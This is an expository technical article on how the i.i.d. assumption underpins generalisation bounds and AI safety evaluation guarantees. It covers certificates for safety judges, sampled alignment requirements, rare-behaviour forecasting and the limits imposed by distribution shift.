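# The i.i.d. assumption in AI alignment guarantees, and what distribution shift and performative feedback do to it

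## The i.i.d. assumption and what it makes provable

Examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) when they all come from one fixed probability distribution and none affects any other, as with repeated rolls of one die. Machine learning relies on this assumption for most of its proofs that a system that did well on examples people have checked will also do well on examples they haven't. Research on AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend, has adopted many of these proofs, along with the assumption. The assumption often fails because users send requests that no tester thought of, attackers choose their inputs deliberately, and a popular model changes the text its successors learn from. How much a failure matters depends on which step of the proof needed the assumption.

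### Risk, samples and exchangeability

Suppose an assistant answers prompts and a grader marks each answer 1 if it is unacceptable and 0 otherwise. That mark is the *loss*. A *distribution* D gives the probability of each prompt the assistant might receive. The assistant's *risk* is its expected loss on D, which here is the share of unacceptable answers it would give over an endless run of prompts from D. Nobody can observe the risk, but a tester can take a *sample* of n prompts from D and compute the *empirical risk*, the average loss on those prompts. A *hypothesis class* is the set of candidate models from which a training procedure selects one. *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) builds the theory of learning on these terms and treats training, in its simplest form, as a search for the candidate with the lowest empirical risk.

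*Exchangeability* is a weaker condition than i.i.d. Examples are exchangeable if shuffling their order leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Every i.i.d. sample is exchangeable, but not every exchangeable sample is i.i.d. For example, when both cards are dealt from a two-card deck, either order is equally likely, but the first card determines the second. Seldin (2025) explains in *Machine Learning* that a new prompt that is exchangeable with the test prompts could just as well have been one of them. So if nobody used those prompts to help choose the model, its empirical risk, averaged over all possible samples, equals its risk. But a tester has only one sample, and the empirical risk on that sample can be far from the risk.

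### The guarantee for one fixed model

L is the model's risk, and Z₁, …, Zₙ are its losses, each between 0 and 1, on the n test prompts. Hoeffding (1963), in *Probability Inequalities for Sums of Bounded Random Variables*, bounded the probability that the average of the Zs exceeds L by ε or more.

1. Every prompt comes from the same D, and the model was fixed before anyone drew the sample, so every Zᵢ has the same expectation, L. Identical distribution enters here and nowhere else.
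2. Pick any λ > 0. The total deviation Σ(Zᵢ − L) reaches nε exactly when e^(λΣ(Zᵢ − L)) reaches e^(λnε). By Markov's inequality (a non-negative quantity reaches a threshold with probability at most its expectation divided by the threshold), the chance of this is at most e^(−λnε) times the expectation of e^(λΣ(Zᵢ − L)).
3. The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials. Independence permits the swap of the expectation of the product for the product of the expectations. This is the only step that uses it.
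4. Because each loss lies between 0 and 1, each factor in the product is at most e^(λ²/8), a fact known as Hoeffding's lemma. The whole bound is then e^(nλ²/8 − λnε). It is smallest at λ = 4ε, where it equals e^(−2nε²).

The same argument handles an average that falls short of L, so the chance of an error of ε or more in either direction is at most 2e^(−2nε²). Setting this equal to a tolerated failure probability δ and solving for ε gives

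ε = √( ln(2/δ) / 2n ).

With 10,000 test prompts and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), ε is 0.0136, or about 1.4 percentage points. If graders reject 3% of the answers, the 95% confidence interval for the risk is 1.6% to 4.4%. The 95% refers to repeated sampling: on average, at most one sample in twenty produces an interval that misses the risk, and we can't tell from a sample whether it is one of these. Halving the margin takes four times as many prompts.

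A test with no failures supports a tighter bound. A model with risk p answers n independent prompts without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For n = 10,000, this probability drops below 5% once p exceeds about 0.03%, so 10,000 answers without a failure imply, with 95% confidence, a risk of at most about 3 in 10,000. At a million prompts a day, a model with that risk could still give about 300 bad answers daily.

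*Fidelity Probes for Specification--Code Alignment* (2026) applies the same inequality to tests of whether software matches its specification. It requires that the checkpoint (the saved version of the system) be independent of the test questions, that the questions be i.i.d. draws, and that the judging procedure either stay fixed or use only randomness included in those draws. A gap between two scores that exceeds the bound suggests that some condition failed but does not identify which one.

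### Choosing among many candidates

Training violates the first of these conditions because it uses the sample to pick the model. Seldin gives the extreme case of predicting from a student's ID number whether their birthday falls on an even or an odd day. There are 2n students, the sample contains n draws from them, and the hypothesis class contains every table from IDs to "even" or "odd". Some table fits the sample perfectly, so its empirical risk is zero. But its predictions are no better than chance for the students outside the sample, who make up at least half of the total, so its risk is at least 1/4 even though the sample is i.i.d.

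The standard remedy is the union bound: the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, however the events overlap. Apply Hoeffding's inequality to each candidate separately, as if it were the only one, and add up the failure probabilities. For a class H with |H| members, the chance that any member's empirical risk is off by more than ε is at most 2|H|e^(−2nε²), and the margin that holds for all of them at once is

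ε = √( ln(2|H|/δ) / 2n ).

The margin covers every candidate in the class, including the one training selects, provided the class is fixed before anyone sees the data. With the same 10,000 prompts and 95% confidence, a team that picks the best of 20 checkpoints has to widen its margin from 1.4 points to 1.8, and a team that picks from 2¹⁰⁰ candidates (about 10³⁰) has to widen it to 6.0. The margin depends on the class size only through its logarithm, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) attributes to searching over the class. In the larger class, the candidate with the lowest empirical risk is at most two margins, or 12 points, worse than the best candidate.

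Some classes are too large for the bound to be useful, even though it depends only on the logarithm of their size. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David point out that a model with d parameters, each stored as a 64-bit number, belongs to a class of at most 2^(64d) members. With 10,000 prompts, the formula then gives a margin above 100 points once the model has about 450 parameters. Large language models have billions, so the bound is vacuous for them. The usual practice is to train on one set of data and apply the fixed-model bound to another, although PAC-Bayes bounds, which weigh candidates by a prior distribution, can sometimes do better. The second set has to play no part in selecting the model. If a team checks it after each revision and keeps the revisions that score well, it has become training data.

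### PAC learning and VC dimension

Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*, turned this kind of guarantee into a definition of learning. The learner receives examples of a concept drawn from an arbitrary distribution D. A class of concepts is learnable if some algorithm, in a feasible number of steps, outputs with probability at least 1 − 1/h a rule whose error is at most 1/h, for any chosen h. Later writers split h into two parameters, ε and δ, and call this *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning. A hypothesis class is PAC learnable if there is an algorithm and a sample size m(ε, δ) such that, for every distribution D, the algorithm given m(ε, δ) i.i.d. examples returns a model with risk at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. This definition assumes that some candidate makes no errors. The *agnostic* version drops that assumption and requires only a risk within ε of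 the best candidate's. Every finite class meets both definitions, by the argument above.

Valiant illustrates the probabilistic part with an urn of very many marbles. If the marbles come in at most ten kinds, then by his formula about 2,900 random draws suffice, with 99% probability, to find kinds that together make up at least 99% of the urn, whatever the proportions are. The strength of PAC theory is that its guarantee likewise holds for every distribution D, without anyone having to know D. But training and evaluation must share the same D, because in Valiant's definition D sets both the chance that an example turns up in training and the weight of that example in the final error.

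The union bound needs a finite class, and many natural classes are infinite, such as all rectangles in a plane. For these, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension replaces the class size. It is the size of the largest set of points that members of the class can label in every possible way. Rectangles with sides parallel to the axes can do this for some sets of four points and for no set of five, so their VC dimension is 4. Even an infinite class can label a sample of n points in only finitely many ways, and when the VC dimension is d, the number of ways grows roughly like nᵈ instead of 2ⁿ. A term of order d ln n therefore replaces the logarithm of |H| in the margin, though the proof is longer and the constants are worse. Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues connected the VC dimension to Valiant's notion of learnability in work they first presented in 1986. For binary classification, a class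 is PAC learnable if and only if its VC dimension is finite.

### What each half of the assumption does

If the samples are independent but not identically distributed, step 3 of the proof still holds but step 1 fails. *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?* (2026) states Hoeffding's inequality for this case. The sample average still concentrates, but around the average of the samples' separate expectations. Suppose 5,000 prompts come from English speakers, for whom the assistant fails 2% of the time, and 5,000 from Welsh speakers, for whom it fails 18% of the time. The measured failure rate will be near 10%, with the full 1.4-point precision. This accurately estimates the risk on an even mixture of the two groups, so little is lost if the assistant is deployed to such a mixture, but it does not estimate the risk for either group alone.

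Giving up independence causes a different problem. In the extreme case, a tester draws one prompt from D and copies it 10,000 times. The copies are exchangeable and each one, taken alone, has distribution D, so the empirical risk is still right on average and step 1 holds. But if the assistant gives the same answer each time, the empirical risk is always 0% or 100%, so step 3 fails.

Real test sets lie in between. Suppose a tester writes 100 templates and fills in each one 100 ways, with different names and places, and the losses of two prompts from the same template have correlation 0.5. In the variance of the average, each loss contributes 1 for itself and 0.5 for each of the other 99 prompts from its template. The variance is therefore 1 + 0.5 × 99 = 50.5 times what independent prompts would give, so the 10,000 prompts give the same precision as 10,000 / 50.5, or about 198, independent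 ones. The factor 50.5 is the survey statistician Leslie Kish's design effect, 1 + ρ(m − 1) for m prompts per group with correlation ρ. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites the design effect as a reason to analyse results by item instead of pooling repeated measurements.

The design effect describes variance, so it doesn't justify putting n = 198 into Hoeffding's formula, which bounds tail probabilities. A rigorous alternative is to average the losses within each template and treat the 100 averages as the sample, provided the tester drew the templates independently. The margin is then 13.6 points, ten times what the formula gives when all 10,000 prompts are treated as independent.

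Allowing for related questions increases the standard error (the usual measure of an average's precision) much more on some benchmarks than on others. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, computed standard errors for Anthropic models with and without this adjustment. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, the adjusted standard error was 3.05 times the unadjusted one, which makes the questions worth roughly 1,000 independent ones. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which puts each of 250 math problems in several languages, and 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test. *GYROval* gives about 50 groups of related questions as the customary minimum for the adjustment, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against building confidence intervals from such standard errors on small benchmarks.

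A similar dependence is easy to miss in cross-validation. An analyst splits the data into K parts and trains K models, each on all the parts but one, then tests each model on the part left out of its training. When K exceeds two, any two of the models share training data. Gorriz (2026) notes in *When Is Accuracy Evidence?* that the gaps between measured and true risk are then generally dependent, so multiplying the expectations of their exponentials, as step 3 does, needs a justification that cross-validation does not provide.

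### From training to test, and from test to use

Seldin lists two assumptions behind the bounds: the sample is i.i.d., and new cases come from the same distribution as the sample. When training and testing use separate data, the second assumption covers two relations that people often confuse, one between training and test data and the other between test and deployment data. If the training data resemble the test data, the model has trained on relevant examples and will probably score well. But the score, good or bad, estimates the risk in deployment only if the test data come from the same distribution as the deployment data.

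The proof for a fixed model does not depend on how the model was trained. If an assistant were trained only on chess manuals, 10,000 i.i.d. prompts from its future users would still measure its risk to within 1.4 points, though that risk would presumably be very high. An assistant trained and tested on examination questions may score 99% on fresh ones, but that score guarantees nothing about its conversations with patients. A safety argument therefore depends on how the test data relate to deployment. Training data that resemble deployment are mainly a way to get a capable model.

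A developer can sometimes make the relation true instead of assuming it. For example, they can log a week of real prompts, choose 10,000 at random, and have people grade the answers. Because the prompts are chosen at random, the bound holds for the model's average loss over that week's prompts, even if the prompts depended on one another in complicated ways. Extending the bound to the following week requires the further premise that the future resembles the past. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2026) accordingly treats the i.i.d. assumption as a kind of "uniformity of nature" principle. If the domain of application changes, it is no longer clear which distribution should define the true risk.

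The theory places no limit on how large the error can be outside the tested distribution. Dietterich (2025), in *Integrating machine learning into safety-critical systems*, observes that the error can be arbitrarily large if operation concentrates on a region that the data covered poorly. Traditional safety engineers guard against this by defining an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which a system may run, and testing across it. He adds that general-purpose AI has no such domain outside narrow applications, so its testers have no agreed distribution to sample from.

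## Alignment guarantees proved for i.i.d. samples

Every guarantee proved for i.i.d. samples holds for one distribution over inputs and outputs, called its *certified distribution*. Researchers who apply the theory to alignment have to choose that distribution, and the value of their guarantee depends on this choice as much as on the mathematics.

### Certificates for safety judges

Developers often use one language model, called a *judge* or guardrail, to read a prompt and another model's answer and mark the pair safe or unsafe. Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, bound how often such a judge disagrees with human labels. They assume that prompts come i.i.d. from one distribution and that one fixed generator answers them, so the prompt–answer pairs are i.i.d. too. They use the same pairs to train the judge and to certify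 it, so the bound for a fixed model does not apply. The ordinary union bound is vacuous for a model with billions of parameters.

A PAC-Bayes bound gets around this by treating the candidates unequally. The union bound gave each of |H| candidates the same share, δ/|H|, of the tolerated failure probability, but the shares only have to add up to δ. A *prior* P assigns each candidate h a weight P(h) before anyone sees the sample, with weights that sum to at most 1. If h gets the share P(h)δ, its margin becomes

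ε = √( (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n ),

which is small for candidates that the prior favoured. The prior doesn't have to be a correct belief about anything. The bound holds for any prior fixed in advance, and a poor one only makes it loose. In the general theory, training returns a *posterior*, which is a distribution over candidates, and the bound charges for how far the posterior has moved from the prior. Lamb and colleagues deploy a single judge, so their posterior puts all its weight on one h and the charge is ln(1/P(h)).

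The prior weights each judge by its *description length*, the number of bits in a file from which a fixed program can rebuild the judge. Each extra bit halves the weight. The program already contains the original guardrail model, so the file only has to record what training changed. The file also has to encode its own length, so that no file is the beginning of another. Otherwise the weights could sum to more than 1.

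When the error rate is low, a sharper inequality does better than the margin above:

kl(r̂ ‖ r) ≤ ( ln(1/P(h)) + ln((2 + √(2n))/δ) ) / n.

Here r̂ is the empirical risk, r is the risk, and kl(a ‖ b) = a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)) measures how far apart the error rates a and b are. The certified error is the largest r that satisfies the inequality.

Suppose a judge's adaptation fits in 80 bits and the judge errs on 5% of 10,000 training examples. Encoding the length takes 11 more bits, so ln(1/P(h)) is at most 91 × ln 2, or 63.1. With δ = 0.05, the other term is 8.0 and the right-hand side is 0.0071. The certified error is then 8.0%, compared with 10.7% under the simpler margin. If the finished judge had instead been tested on 10,000 fresh examples with the same 5% error, the bound would be about 5.6%. Reusing the training data therefore raises the bound by about 2.5 points.

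Eighty bits is a realistic size only for an unusually small adaptation. The usual method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), adds small trained matrices to the model's weights. On the largest benchmark, describing these matrices took 0.8 million to 28 million bits, more than two bits per training example. LoRA-GT, a variant by Lamb and colleagues, trains as little as one number per layer, which sets the strength of a fixed change to that layer's weights. It rounds these numbers to a few bits each and stores one scale for all of them. A guardrail with 32 layers then needs 64 bits for the numbers, 16 for the scale, and a few more for the random seed and the choice of settings.

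The experiments tested five guardrail models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, two from the Llama Guard 3 family and three from Qwen3Guard, on four benchmarks of labelled safety data. The ranges below cover all five models. Certified errors hold with 95% confidence, and measured errors come from separate test examples.

| Benchmark | Examples used to train and certify | Certified error, LoRA-GT | Measured error, LoRA-GT | Measured error, standard LoRA |
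|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 36.0–39.5% | 14.3–20.4% | 8.7–11.2% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 25.8–30.5% | 13.4–20.2% | 8.0–11.6% |
| Aegis 2.0 | 28,984 | 17.8–32.2% | 13.9–28.2% | 10.6–11.8% |
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 16.9–22.6% | 16.2–21.3% | 14.0–14.6% |

On BeaverTails, the certified bounds are within two percentage points of the measured error, which is remarkably close for bounds computed on training data. But the standard LoRA judges were more accurate on every benchmark, and their certificates were all vacuous, so a developer who requires a useful certificate of this kind has to deploy a less accurate judge. The loss also counts missed dangers and false alarms equally, so a certified error of 17% doesn't limit the share of dangerous answers that get through.

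The held-out test from the previous section can give a tighter bound than these certificates. Egida has 196 test examples, and Hoeffding's inequality on those alone bounds the error of the least accurate standard LoRA judge at about 22%, even after a union bound over the six configurations tried. The certified bounds for LoRA-GT are much looser, at 36% or more. Lamb and colleagues found much the same when they varied how much training data to hold out. On the two small benchmarks, their certificate was up to 0.27 tighter than the validation bound when the held-out share was tiny, but looser once that share reached about 10%. Their certificates are most useful where labels are so scarce that holding out a tenth of them would harm training, or where the aim is to learn why a judge generalises, since a held-out test doesn't take into account how simple the adaptation is.

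The certificate also requires that the original guardrail and the prior be independent of the certification sample. All four benchmarks are public. Lamb and colleagues are not aware that any of them went into the guardrails' training data, but an outsider can't easily confirm that none did.

A certificate no longer holds if the generator, the decoding settings (how the generator picks each word), the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) or the distribution of prompts changes. The BeaverTails certificates therefore apply only to answers by Alpaca-7B. The Egida certificates apply to a mixture of ten open models and do not carry over to any one of them. Certificates can cover hostile prompts, and Egida consists of attempts to get round safety training, but the mix of attacks has to stay the same. After a change, a developer can recompute the certificate with one pass over newly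 labelled examples. But since the judge is already fixed and the examples are new, the ordinary held-out bound also applies, and it is tighter because it has no penalty for description length.

### Aligned-PAC and sampled requirements

Even a judge that matched its labels perfectly would enforce only what those labels capture. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) starts from this gap between what developers measure and what they want. Its example is a self-driving car that learns by imitating human drivers. The model can raise its average imitation score by improving on wide, empty roads while getting worse at handling rare hazards, because those hazards barely affect the average.

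*Aligned-PAC* learning replaces the single score with many requirements. A requirement, also called a proxy, consists of a loss function ℓ, a distribution D of examples and a threshold τ for acceptable loss. For a driving model, one requirement might limit imitation error in ordinary traffic, and another might limit the collision rate in a set of hazardous scenes. A model satisfies a requirement if its expected loss on D is at most τ. Reducing the loss further gives no extra credit, so low imitation error can't compensate for a collision rate above its threshold. The requirements follow a distribution T, and the aim is to learn a model that rarely violates a requirement drawn from T, including requirements not used in training.

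Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua measure a violation as the square of the amount by which the expected loss exceeds τ, or zero if it doesn't. Losses and thresholds lie between 0 and 1. The average of this squared excess over T is the model's risk on the whole population of requirements. The *misalignment gap* is that risk minus the same average over the training requirements. A large gap means that violations are worse in general than in training, but a small gap implies low risk only if the training violations are also small.

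Their Theorem 1 gives the number of samples that suffices to estimate the gap to within ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The evaluator fixes the model, draws N fresh requirements from T and tests each on k fresh examples. They then draw N times, with replacement, from the training requirements, again with k fresh examples each, and subtract one average from the other. It is enough to take

N = 8 ln(4/δ) / ε² and k = 1/ε, both rounded up.

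For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this takes 3,506 fresh requirements and 3,506 training requirements, with 10 examples each, or 70,120 examples in all.

The proof splits each average's error into two parts. The first is sampling error, and Hoeffding's inequality, applied to the N scores, keeps their average within ε/4 of its expectation. The second is a bias from judging each requirement on only k examples. Suppose a model's loss on some requirement is a fair coin flip and the threshold is 1/2. The true violation is zero, but the average of k flips is often above 1/2, and averages below 1/2 don't offset those above it, so the expected score is 1/(8k), or 0.0125 for k = 10. In general the bias is at most 1/(4k), which is also at most ε/4. Each average is therefore off by at most ε/2, and the difference between the averages is off by at most ε.

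Because the risk squares each overshoot, a model that overshot every threshold in T by 30 percentage points would have a population risk of only 0.09, which is below ε = 0.1. To detect a uniform overshoot of 10 points, the evaluator needs an ε of about 0.01, which raises N to about 350,000. Another estimator in the same paper tests most requirements on very few examples, which reduces the total number of examples from order 1/ε³ to order 1/ε². It still needs order 1/ε² requirements, and Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua prove that no method can improve on that order in the worst case, even if it is given the exact score for each requirement it tests.

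The pass/fail certificate requires fewer examples because it addresses a narrower question. The evaluator accepts the model only if it passes every sampled requirement. For 95% confidence that at most 10% of requirements are violated by more than 0.1, the formulas give 60 requirements with 35 examples each, or 2,100 examples in total. A model that exactly meets its thresholds will often fail by chance, so only a model that meets them with some margin is likely to pass.

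All of these results assume that whole requirements are i.i.d., as well as the examples within each requirement. The independent terms in the proof of Hoeffding's inequality are now scores on requirements instead of losses on prompts. A developer can draw prompts at random from a log of real use, but there is no log of human intentions from which to draw requirements. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua list the construction of T as an open problem. They suggest that an AI agent could write the requirements, and a fixed generator with fresh randomness for each draw would make the draws i.i.d. The certificate would then cover the requirements this generator tends to write, and no number of draws would reveal a blind spot that the generator shares with the model under test. A generator that studied the model's failures might write more informative requirements, but its output would no longer come from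 a fixed distribution.

The sample sizes also apply only to checking a finished model. The paper leaves open how many requirements a model must train on before it satisfies unseen ones. Its training method repeatedly puts more weight on the requirements a model is failing. The method's guarantee covers only the training requirements and assumes that some model in the class satisfies all of them by a margin.

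### Failures too rare for the test

A requirement with probability 1 in 10,000 under T has about a 70% chance of never appearing in 3,506 draws. Rare bad answers can be missed in the same way. The earlier bound for a test without failures is an instance of the rule of three, which says that if n i.i.d. trials produce no failures, the failure rate is at most about 3/n, with 95% confidence. With n = 10,000, that still allows up to about 300,000 failures in a billion uses. Lowering the bound to one failure per billion uses would take about three billion trials without a failure.

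Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the rule to public safety benchmarks. If a model gave no harmful answers to the 520 prompts of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, the rule would bound its rate of harmful answers at 0.57%, or one in 174. A model with a true rate of one in 1,000 would have a 59% chance of a clean result. Benchmarks of this size can still provide considerable evidence about common failures, but almost none about catastrophic ones. A clean result on all 520 prompts multiplies the odds in favour of a harm rate of 0.5% over 1% by about 14, but the odds in favour of 0.05% over 0.1% by only 1.3.

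The rule counts independent trials, but published results often leave it unclear what counted as a trial. Kaur's example is the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reports four flagged prompts out of 328. The testers sampled five answers to each prompt, and the card doesn't say how many of the 1,640 answers were bad. Users receive individual answers, so the rate that matters for deployment can't be calculated. Kaur counts a hundred prompts from a human attacker as one trial if each prompt is chosen in light of the last reply. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), which audits developers' reports, adds that a "0%" with no denominator or rounding rule doesn't establish that the count was zero.

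### Forecasting rare behaviours

Marking each answer pass or fail discards information. Two prompts may both draw refusals in a test, although one would draw a harmful answer once in a thousand tries and the other once in a billion. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses the *elicitation probability*, the chance that a given prompt produces a given behaviour. For one specific output, this can be calculated from the model's word probabilities without sampling.

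To forecast the worst prompts, Jones and colleagues rank the test prompts by elicitation probability p and transform each p into a score, −ln(−ln p). Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that for many distributions the top scores rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of prompts. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores and extend it. Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has p = 10⁻⁶ and the worst in 1,000 has p = 10⁻⁴. The exponent has moved a third of the way to zero, from −6 to −4, and on a straight line it moves a third of the remaining way with every further factor of ten. The predicted p is therefore about 0.2% for the worst prompt in 10,000 and 1.7% for the worst in 100,000.

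The method was tested on Claude models with up to 100,000 generated prompts for each dangerous substance. Of the misuse forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true value. The average error over all the settings for the worst prompt was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so some misses were much larger. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

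When many different wordings can express a behaviour, estimating how often it occurs requires sampling answers, and rare behaviours require many samples. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) asked five open models 313 harmful questions, repeating each question 10,000 times per model. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the questions when it answered once with its most likely words, and to 74% at least once in 10,000 tries. To reduce the number of samples needed, they altered each model's internal activations to make harmful answers common and sampled from the altered version. They then weighted each answer by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the altered one, so an answer made 1,000 times likelier counted as a thousandth of an answer. These estimates matched those from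 brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

In the same experiments, the estimated probability of harm depended strongly on the distribution of prompts. Rewording a question, without any adversarial trick, sometimes changed the probability by several orders of magnitude. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, rewording raised the estimate for Phi-4 from about one in a million to 19%.

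Both groups assume that test prompts and deployment prompts are independent draws from one distribution, and both tested their forecasts on data that nearly met this assumption. Jones and colleagues drew both sets of prompts from the same generator, and say that they did not study distribution shift. Angell and colleagues took 25 paraphrases of each of 309 questions and split the 7,725 results at random, using 30% for evaluation and 70% to stand in for deployment. On average, seven or eight paraphrases of each question were in the evaluation set, so most of the deployment prompts were new wordings of questions already used there. The good fit is therefore evidence that the forecasts extrapolate to larger numbers of prompts, but it is weak evidence that they hold for new kinds of prompts, and weaker still for attackers who adapt to the model.

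OpenAI has tested the assumption more stringently with a method it calls Deployment Simulation. Before a release, the company replays past ChatGPT conversations with the new model and counts 20 kinds of undesired behaviour. It analysed about 1.3 million conversations with several GPT-5 models and compared its forecasts with the models' behaviour after release. In the study of GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted the direction of change 92% of the time for behaviours whose rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, according to *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. In 8 of 11 comparisons within that group, its estimates were closer to the new model's production rates than the previous model's rates were.

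That is evidence that ordinary use changes slowly enough between releases for last month's conversations to stand in for next month's. Few others can run the same check, because outside evaluators generally can't see real users' conversations, as OpenAI acknowledges. The replay also contains only requests made to earlier models. If a new model can do something they couldn't, people will start asking for it, but the old conversations will include few or no such requests.

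## What a change of distribution does to a guarantee

Last month's conversations represent next month's only while users keep asking for similar things. When their requests change, the deployment distribution P no longer matches the certified distribution Q. How much of a guarantee still holds depends mostly on how far apart P and Q are. The hardest case is a model that can detect whether a prompt came from P or Q.

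### Covariate, label and concept shift

Each case a model is given consists of an input x, such as a prompt, and the correct response y, such as an acceptable answer or the label "harmful". The probability of the pair is the probability of x times the probability of y given x, or equivalently the probability of y times the probability of x given y. The usual names for kinds of shift depend on which of these factors changes.

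In *covariate shift*, the mix of inputs changes but the correct response to each input stays the same. Suppose 1% of an assistant's test prompts are medical questions, and the share rises to 20% when a hospital adopts it. The correct answer to each question is still the same.

In *label shift*, the labels become more or less common, but the inputs that carry each label look the same as before. Suppose an assistant that screens requests misses 10% of the harmful ones and wrongly refuses 2% of the harmless ones. Its error rate is 2.1% when 1% of requests are harmful and 2.8% when 10% are. A tester who recorded the rates of misses and wrong refusals separately can calculate the 2.8% without a new test.

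In *concept shift*, the correct response to the same input changes. If a regulator withdraws a drug on Tuesday, an assistant that correctly recommended it on Monday would be wrong to give the same answer to the same prompt on Wednesday. A log of prompts won't show this shift, because the prompts haven't changed. Real deployments usually mix all three kinds of shift.

### How far the risk can move

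The *total variation distance* between P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. For losses between 0 and 1, the risks under P and Q differ by at most this distance. To prove this, write z for a pair (x, y) and ℓ(z) for the model's expected loss on it.

1. The change in risk is the sum of (P(z) − Q(z)) ℓ(z) over all pairs z.
2. Wherever P(z) is smaller than Q(z), the term is negative or zero, so dropping it can only raise the sum.
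3. In the terms that remain, ℓ(z) is at most 1, so replacing it with 1 can only raise the sum again.
4. The result is P(A) − Q(A), where A is the set of pairs that are likelier in deployment than in the test. This is a difference in the probability of one event, so it is at most the total variation distance.

Swapping P and Q gives the same limit on how far the risk can fall.

Suppose the certified error is 1%, and 95% of deployment follows the certified distribution while 5% is unlike anything in the test. The theorem gives a limit of 6%. Direct calculation gives a slightly tighter limit of 5.95% (0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 100%), so the error could be almost six times the certified figure. To guarantee an error below 2%, the unfamiliar share has to stay below about 1%.

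The error can reach this limit. In the hospital example, if the mix of prompts is otherwise unchanged, the distance is 0.20 − 0.01 = 0.19, so a 1% error could rise to 20%. This happens if the assistant fails on every medical question and on nothing else. The damage is usually smaller, but the certificate doesn't show which prompts cause the 1% of failures.

The proof also covers concept shift because it uses input-label pairs. If the distance is computed on inputs alone, the bound needs an extra term for how much the correct labels differ, as in Tian's (2024) *Lecture 2*. Both versions require knowing the distance, which generally can't be estimated from samples. Two samples of 10,000 long prompts may share no prompts even when both come from the same distribution, so a naive comparison would put them at the maximum distance of 1.

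### The Ben-David bound

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, replaced total variation with a distance that samples can reveal. Total variation considers every possible event, including many that have nothing to do with any candidate model's mistakes. Their distance considers only events of the form "candidates h and h′ disagree on this input". For a class of yes/no classifiers with VC dimension d, and m unlabelled inputs from each distribution, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate h satisfies

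R_P(h) ≤ R_Q(h) + ½Δ + 4√( (2d ln(2m) + ln(2/δ)) / m ) + λ.

R_Q(h) is the risk on the certified distribution, which the methods of the earlier sections can estimate.

The term ½Δ measures how far the unlabelled samples differ. It is the largest gap, over all pairs of candidates, between how often the pair disagrees on the test inputs and how often it disagrees on the deployment inputs. In principle, an analyst can compute it by finding the classifier that best separates test inputs from deployment inputs. The more accurate that classifier is, the larger the term. Finding the best classifier is computationally intractable for most classes, so in practice analysts use a good one.

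The square-root term accounts for the finite samples. With d = 10, δ = 0.05 and 10,000 inputs from each side, it is 0.57, which is too large to be useful. With a million inputs from each side, it falls to 0.07. For a large language model, whose VC dimension is enormous, the formula gives no usable number, but its terms still show what a developer would need to know.

The last term, λ, is the lowest total of test error and deployment error that any single candidate achieves. The proof compares h with the candidate that achieves this total, h*. The deployment error of h is at most the deployment error of h* plus the rate at which h and h* disagree in deployment. This disagreement rate is at most ½Δ higher than the rate at which they disagree on the test distribution, which is itself at most the test error of h plus the test error of h*. The two errors of h* add up to λ.

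Computing λ requires the deployment error of h*, and therefore the correct labels for deployment inputs, which unlabelled logs don't contain. If users in a new country ask familiar questions that have different right answers there, Δ may be close to zero while λ is large, and someone who checks only the logs would miss the problem. Training on labelled deployment examples makes the unknown part smaller. If these examples get half the weight, the combined error that training minimises differs from the deployment error by at most half of ½Δ + λ.

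### What no algorithm can do without deployment labels

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proves that in general no algorithm can guarantee a low error on P without both a small λ and a small distance. The learner in this setting receives labelled examples from Q and unlabelled inputs from P.

Their simplest construction puts the inputs at evenly spaced points on a line. The source distribution uses only the odd-numbered points, all labelled 0, and the target distribution uses only the even-numbered points. The candidates are cut-off rules, which label everything to the left of some point 1 and everything else 0. Two such rules disagree on an interval, and every interval contains nearly the same share of odd and even points, so the distance is close to zero. The even points could all be labelled 0 or all be labelled 1, and the learner receives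 the same data in both cases. The error rates of any rule it returns add up to 1 across the two cases, so the rule is wrong at least half the time in at least one of them.

The covariate shift assumption holds in both worlds, because no point occurs in both distributions and so no point changes its label. This is a serious weakness of the assumption for language models, because long prompts rarely recur word for word and almost any labelling of new prompts is therefore consistent with it.

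The theorems show that assuming covariate shift and a small distance is not enough for a guarantee, and neither is assuming covariate shift and a small λ. In either case, for any learner and any sample sizes, some labelling gives the learner an error of at least 1/2 at least half the time. A small distance and a small λ are enough together, even without covariate shift. So no one can certify a model for a new population from old labels and new logs without also assuming that some candidate does well on both the old and new populations.

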